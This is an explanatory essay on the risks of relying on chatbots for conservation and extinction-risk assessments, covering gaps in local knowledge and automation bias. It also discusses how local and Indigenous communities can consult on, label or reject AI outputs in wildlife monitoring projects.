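Some conservation decisions now draw on chatbots as well as images and counts. In their June 2026 article for The Conversation, Cloete, Spear and three colleagues describe chatbots that read hundreds of scientific papers to help assess a species' risk of extinction. Others can draft environmental impact assessments, the reports that inform decisions about developing land. The article draws on a review of emerging issues by 14 experts on biodiversity in South Africa. It calls using chatbots for these assessments a tempting shortcut and points out that AI can read only digitised information.

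A chatbot's answer can leave out local knowledge because nobody wrote it down, or because the model's training text includes little from the region or in its languages. If most of that text comes from Europe and North America, the chatbot may present methods that work there as general advice. A manager elsewhere who accepts the advice despite a local person's objection could be showing automation bias.

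Some evidence supports this worry. Ammar and colleagues cite research that raises concerns that language models perform unevenly across languages, regions and gender, and they note that training data favour well-studied species and places. Errors are therefore more likely where local knowledge is most needed, but this evidence doesn't show how often managers follow a chatbot instead of the people who live there.

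Ammar and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Iyer and others, in which language models performed about as well as experts at finding information under controlled conditions. They add that general-purpose models remain unreliable when used without such careful design.

A test of this kind measures how well a model finds information in its sources, not whether those sources contain what a manager needs. Suppose the managers of a floodplain have 100 questions. Published research answers 60 of them, and only local people can answer the rest. A chatbot that found every published answer would score 100% on a test written from the research, but it could properly answer only 60 of the managers' questions and might also give confident answers to the other 40.

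A better test of the concern would have people from the area write some of the questions and grade the answers without knowing whether each came from a chatbot or an expert. Running the test in several regions and languages would show whether the chatbot did worse in some of them.

Adding local knowledge to the training data might improve the answers, but some communities don't want this. Nicole Horseherder, a Navajo environmental activist, told Mongabay (2026) that Indigenous knowledge is not data to be harvested. The Mongabay commentary *AI-centered conservation efforts can only be ethical if Indigenous people help lead* (2026) argues that responsible projects must determine whether such knowledge belongs in an AI system at all, as well as how to include it. If a community refuses, developers could respect that by having the chatbot send users to the community with questions about its land.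 This would take longer, but the community could explain its answer and decide what to keep private.

### Consulting, labelling and rejecting

Projects often describe all local involvement as participation, but being asked for advice is very different from being able to stop a decision.

| What local people do | Errors this can catch | Evidence that it reduces error |
|---|---|---|
| Advise on questions and sites | Wrong measure, missing species, gaps in coverage | Strong in the bowhead whale case; not measured in Kakadu |
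| Label or verify images | Wrong species names, false reports | Good for volunteers in general; no error rate reported for the Warddeken rangers |
| Reject an output | Results that conflict with what people see on the ground | No measured effect in the Australian projects |

Consultation can correct errors that checking images would not reveal. Iñupiat hunters told scientists where uncounted bowhead whales were, and surveys then found them. But the organisation that asks for advice can ignore it, and the advice can be wrong. In Kakadu, the clearest benefit of consultation was that the project measured what the owners cared about and avoided places they wanted to protect. That benefit concerns fairness and consent, and does not depend on whether the goose counts were accurate.

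Labelling lets people correct the software directly. Volunteers in the Serengeti project, who didn't have to be local, corrected most of the software's mistakes. People from the area may know the animals better, but they can still make the same mistake as the software, as volunteers in Kenya did with zebras.

Local people can also do all the labelling. The Alberta Biodiversity Monitoring Institute's *Buffalo Lake Métis Settlement* describes a survey in western Canada in which members of a Métis community, one of the country's Indigenous peoples, tagged every picture from 40 cameras. The survey records how much wildlife there is before possible development in one of its two areas. If development goes ahead, the community will have first-hand knowledge of the evidence about earlier conditions. Tagging every picture takes longer than having software remove the empty ones first, but it avoids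 the risk that software will discard a picture of an animal before a person has seen it.

Labelling alone gives people no authority. A company could pay local people to label every animal in its pictures and then ignore their views on what the results mean. Workers who only label may not learn which decision their labels support.

A community that can reject an AI system's outputs can protect itself from results it considers wrong or harmful, but the effect on accuracy depends on which outputs people reject. Suppose a system produces estimates for 100 sites, and ten are wrong. If local reviewers reject eight of the wrong estimates and nine of the right ones, 83 remain and two are wrong, an error rate of 2.4%. If they reject 17 at random, the error rate stays at about 10%. They could raise it if they mostly rejected accurate but unwelcome results, such as evidence that a food species was declining.

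Scientists and officials can also reject unwelcome results, as the Canadian fisheries department did with the inshore fishers' review of its cod estimates. The possibility of bias is a reason to record and test all rejections, but it does not justify denying local people the power to reject results.

A project could ask reviewers to give a reason each time they reject a result. If a reviewer says the count is wrong, the project should count again. It could also have someone independently recount a random sample of accepted and rejected results, which would show whether local reviewers were catching errors and which ones they missed. If a reviewer says the place should not have been photographed, the project should delete the picture even if the count was correct, because the objection is that the project never had permission to collect it.
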